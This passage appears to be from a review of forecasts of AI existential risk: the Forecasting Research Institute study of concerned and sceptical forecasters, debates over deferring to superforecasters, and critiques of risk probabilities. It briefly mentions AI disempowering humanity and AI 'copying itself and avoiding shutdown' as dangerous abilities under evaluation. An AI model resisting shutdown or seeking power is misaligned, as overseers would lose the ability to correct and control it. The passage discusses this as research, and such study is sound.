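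### An attempt to find the source of the disagreement

Better forecasts of AI capabilities would settle much of the argument about AI risk if people disagreed mainly because they expected different rates of progress. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested whether this was the main reason in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute. In April and May 2023 they brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

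| Median forecast | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

"Powerful AI" meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The concerned group and the sceptics gave it almost the same median probability, but their final median estimates of catastrophe differed by a factor of about 170. If a catastrophe requires powerful AI, these medians imply that the chance of catastrophe once such AI exists is roughly 23% for the concerned group and about 0.13% for the sceptics.

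Questions about progress in many AI capabilities and about near-term economic effects turned out to be poor at changing minds. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, but even its answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. Sceptics generally gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, and said they would respond more to real demonstrations of danger.

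The groups did disagree about how long AI would take to get far beyond humans in *all* relevant domains, a much higher bar than "powerful AI" or an APS system. Some sceptics also thought that physical abilities would be important for causing severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still need people. So someone can accept the feasibility premise but reject the rest of Carlsmith's argument because they expect dangerously superhuman AI only centuries from now.

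The study was small, and the organisers chose people because they disagreed about risk. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and people in the effective altruism community referred the concerned participants. We therefore can't infer from it why AI researchers in general disagree. But the two sides in the study didn't disagree because they hadn't listened to each other. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

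### Whether to defer to forecasters

Carlsmith moved his estimate only slightly after the superforecasters put the overall risk at 1%. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their raw numbers on long-range questions. He had already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried about AI than he is. He also regarded the last premise, that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, as largely an ethical question, which a good forecasting record does not especially qualify someone to answer.

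He accepted that he had to lower his estimate a little, because a higher answer from the superforecasters would have raised it. But the more he had expected a lower answer, the less it should change his estimate. Suppose he started at 10%, thought there was an 80% chance that their answer would be lower than his, and would have moved to 14% if it were higher. A lower answer then has to move him to 9%, because the average of the two new estimates, weighted by how likely he thought each was, must equal his starting point (0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 14% = 10%).

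A commenter on the study by Rosenberg and colleagues argues for deferring more to skilled forecasters. The commenter says that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade smart people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that an argument is not an exception. The commenter adds that people who work on AI safety have a personal stake in the risk being real, since it would make their work some of the most important in history. Another commenter points out that anyone predicting something unprecedented has to explain why the future will differ from the past, while a sceptic can just point to history. The worried side may therefore rely on long arguments because of the position it is defending.

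A reader should give the superforecasters' estimates the same weight throughout the argument, unless there is a good reason to trust them more on some premises than on others. The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith about feasibility but much less worried about what would follow. Combining their 80% for feasibility with Carlsmith's other numbers gives 6.3%, over six times the superforecasters' own estimate of the risk. Without a good reason, a reader who does this is deferring to them only where it raises the risk estimate. One such reason could be that forecasters are better at judging technology than at judging how AI systems will behave.

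### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base decisions on anyone's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from thousands of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the chance of a large asteroid strike from physics and records of small impacts. There are no similar past events and no reliable theory for extinction from AI, so they regard the estimates as guesses. They accept that forecasts may still help companies and other private decision makers, but think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a better justification than a guess.

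They also argue that a good track record can't show who is right about very rare events. In their example, one forecaster always knows the true probability, and another is just as good but never gives an answer below 1%. The second will overestimate one-in-a-million risks by a factor of 10,000, but by their calculation it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the difference in Brier scores. The two forecasters predict different events, which adds a great deal of luck. If both predicted the same events, roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough, still far more than anyone can make and score.

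titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, reaches a similar conclusion about data. A trend line based on deaths from today's AI would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but it would say nothing about the future systems that people are worried about.

These objections are much weaker against the feasibility premise than against an estimate of extinction. A probability of 65% or 80% is not a tail risk, so the problem with tiny probabilities doesn't arise. Forecasters can also draw on trends in what AI systems can do, and some forecasts about nearby milestones have already been settled. The objection about theory still applies, because Narayanan and Kapoor criticise models like Cotra's for relying on shaky assumptions about the brain's computing power. Sarma and colleagues also point to an analysis of 95 old predictions about AI, which found that experts'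 dates could not be distinguished from those of non-experts or from those of predictions that had already failed.

Molly Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that probabilities for such events can be useful for policy. Hickman works for Metaculus and so has an interest in the answer. According to a summary posted with the essay, numbers let people track who is consistently right about AI progress, and they can be used alongside scenario planning. Carlsmith similarly argues in his report that our actions often amount to bets about the future even if we refuse to state a probability. A government that ignores the risk because it can't be measured is acting as if it were small. It still has to justify restrictions to the public, but it also needs a justification for doing nothing.

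A single probability doesn't show how much of an answer comes from evidence and how much from ignorance. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes asking experts for three numbers that add up to 100%: how certain they are that something will happen, how certain they are that it won't, and how much they don't know. If an expert gives the feasibility premise a probability of 65%, they could be 65% certain that APS systems will be feasible and 35% certain that they won't. They could also be 13% and 7% certain, which is the same ratio, with the other 80% being ignorance. In the second case, they should be much quicker to change their mind. Readers would still have to decide how to treat the ignorance, and anyone who wants to multiply the probabilities of six premises together still needs a single number for each.

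Some decisions hardly depend on the forecast date. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments prepare for a range of dates and invest in things that would be valuable whichever date is right, such as technical expertise and the ability to test AI systems.

### How philosophers use the forecasts

Philosophers who write about AI risk often cite the same surveys, but for different purposes. Thorstad mentions them as a sign that many researchers sympathise with claims about existential risk. This is a separate finding from the forecast dates. A researcher can be worried about AI and not expect HLMI until 2100, so evidence that experts are concerned is not evidence for the feasibility premise. Thorstad's own objections are mainly to the later steps of the argument, so no change in the surveyed dates would answer them.

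Thorstad also restates Carlsmith's premises without the condition that the earlier ones are true. This suits a philosophical argument, where the conclusion follows if every premise is true. But a reader can't just multiply the probabilities of the restated premises, because they may depend on one another. If six unconditional premises are each 90% likely, the chance that all six are true could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. So a reader can find each premise plausible without being committed to thinking the conclusion is likely.

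In 2024, the philosopher Leonard Dung argued that AI will disempower humanity by 2100. The argument begins with a stronger claim than Carlsmith's, that by then it will be practically possible to build AI capable of doing this. Dung supports the claim with the speed of recent progress and the abilities that AI systems already have, so it doesn't depend on what survey respondents meant by "every task". It is easier to defend than Carlsmith's claim because its deadline is later, but harder because it requires more capable AI. A forecast of APS systems can't establish it, because Carlsmith deliberately included some systems that might be too weak to threaten anyone.
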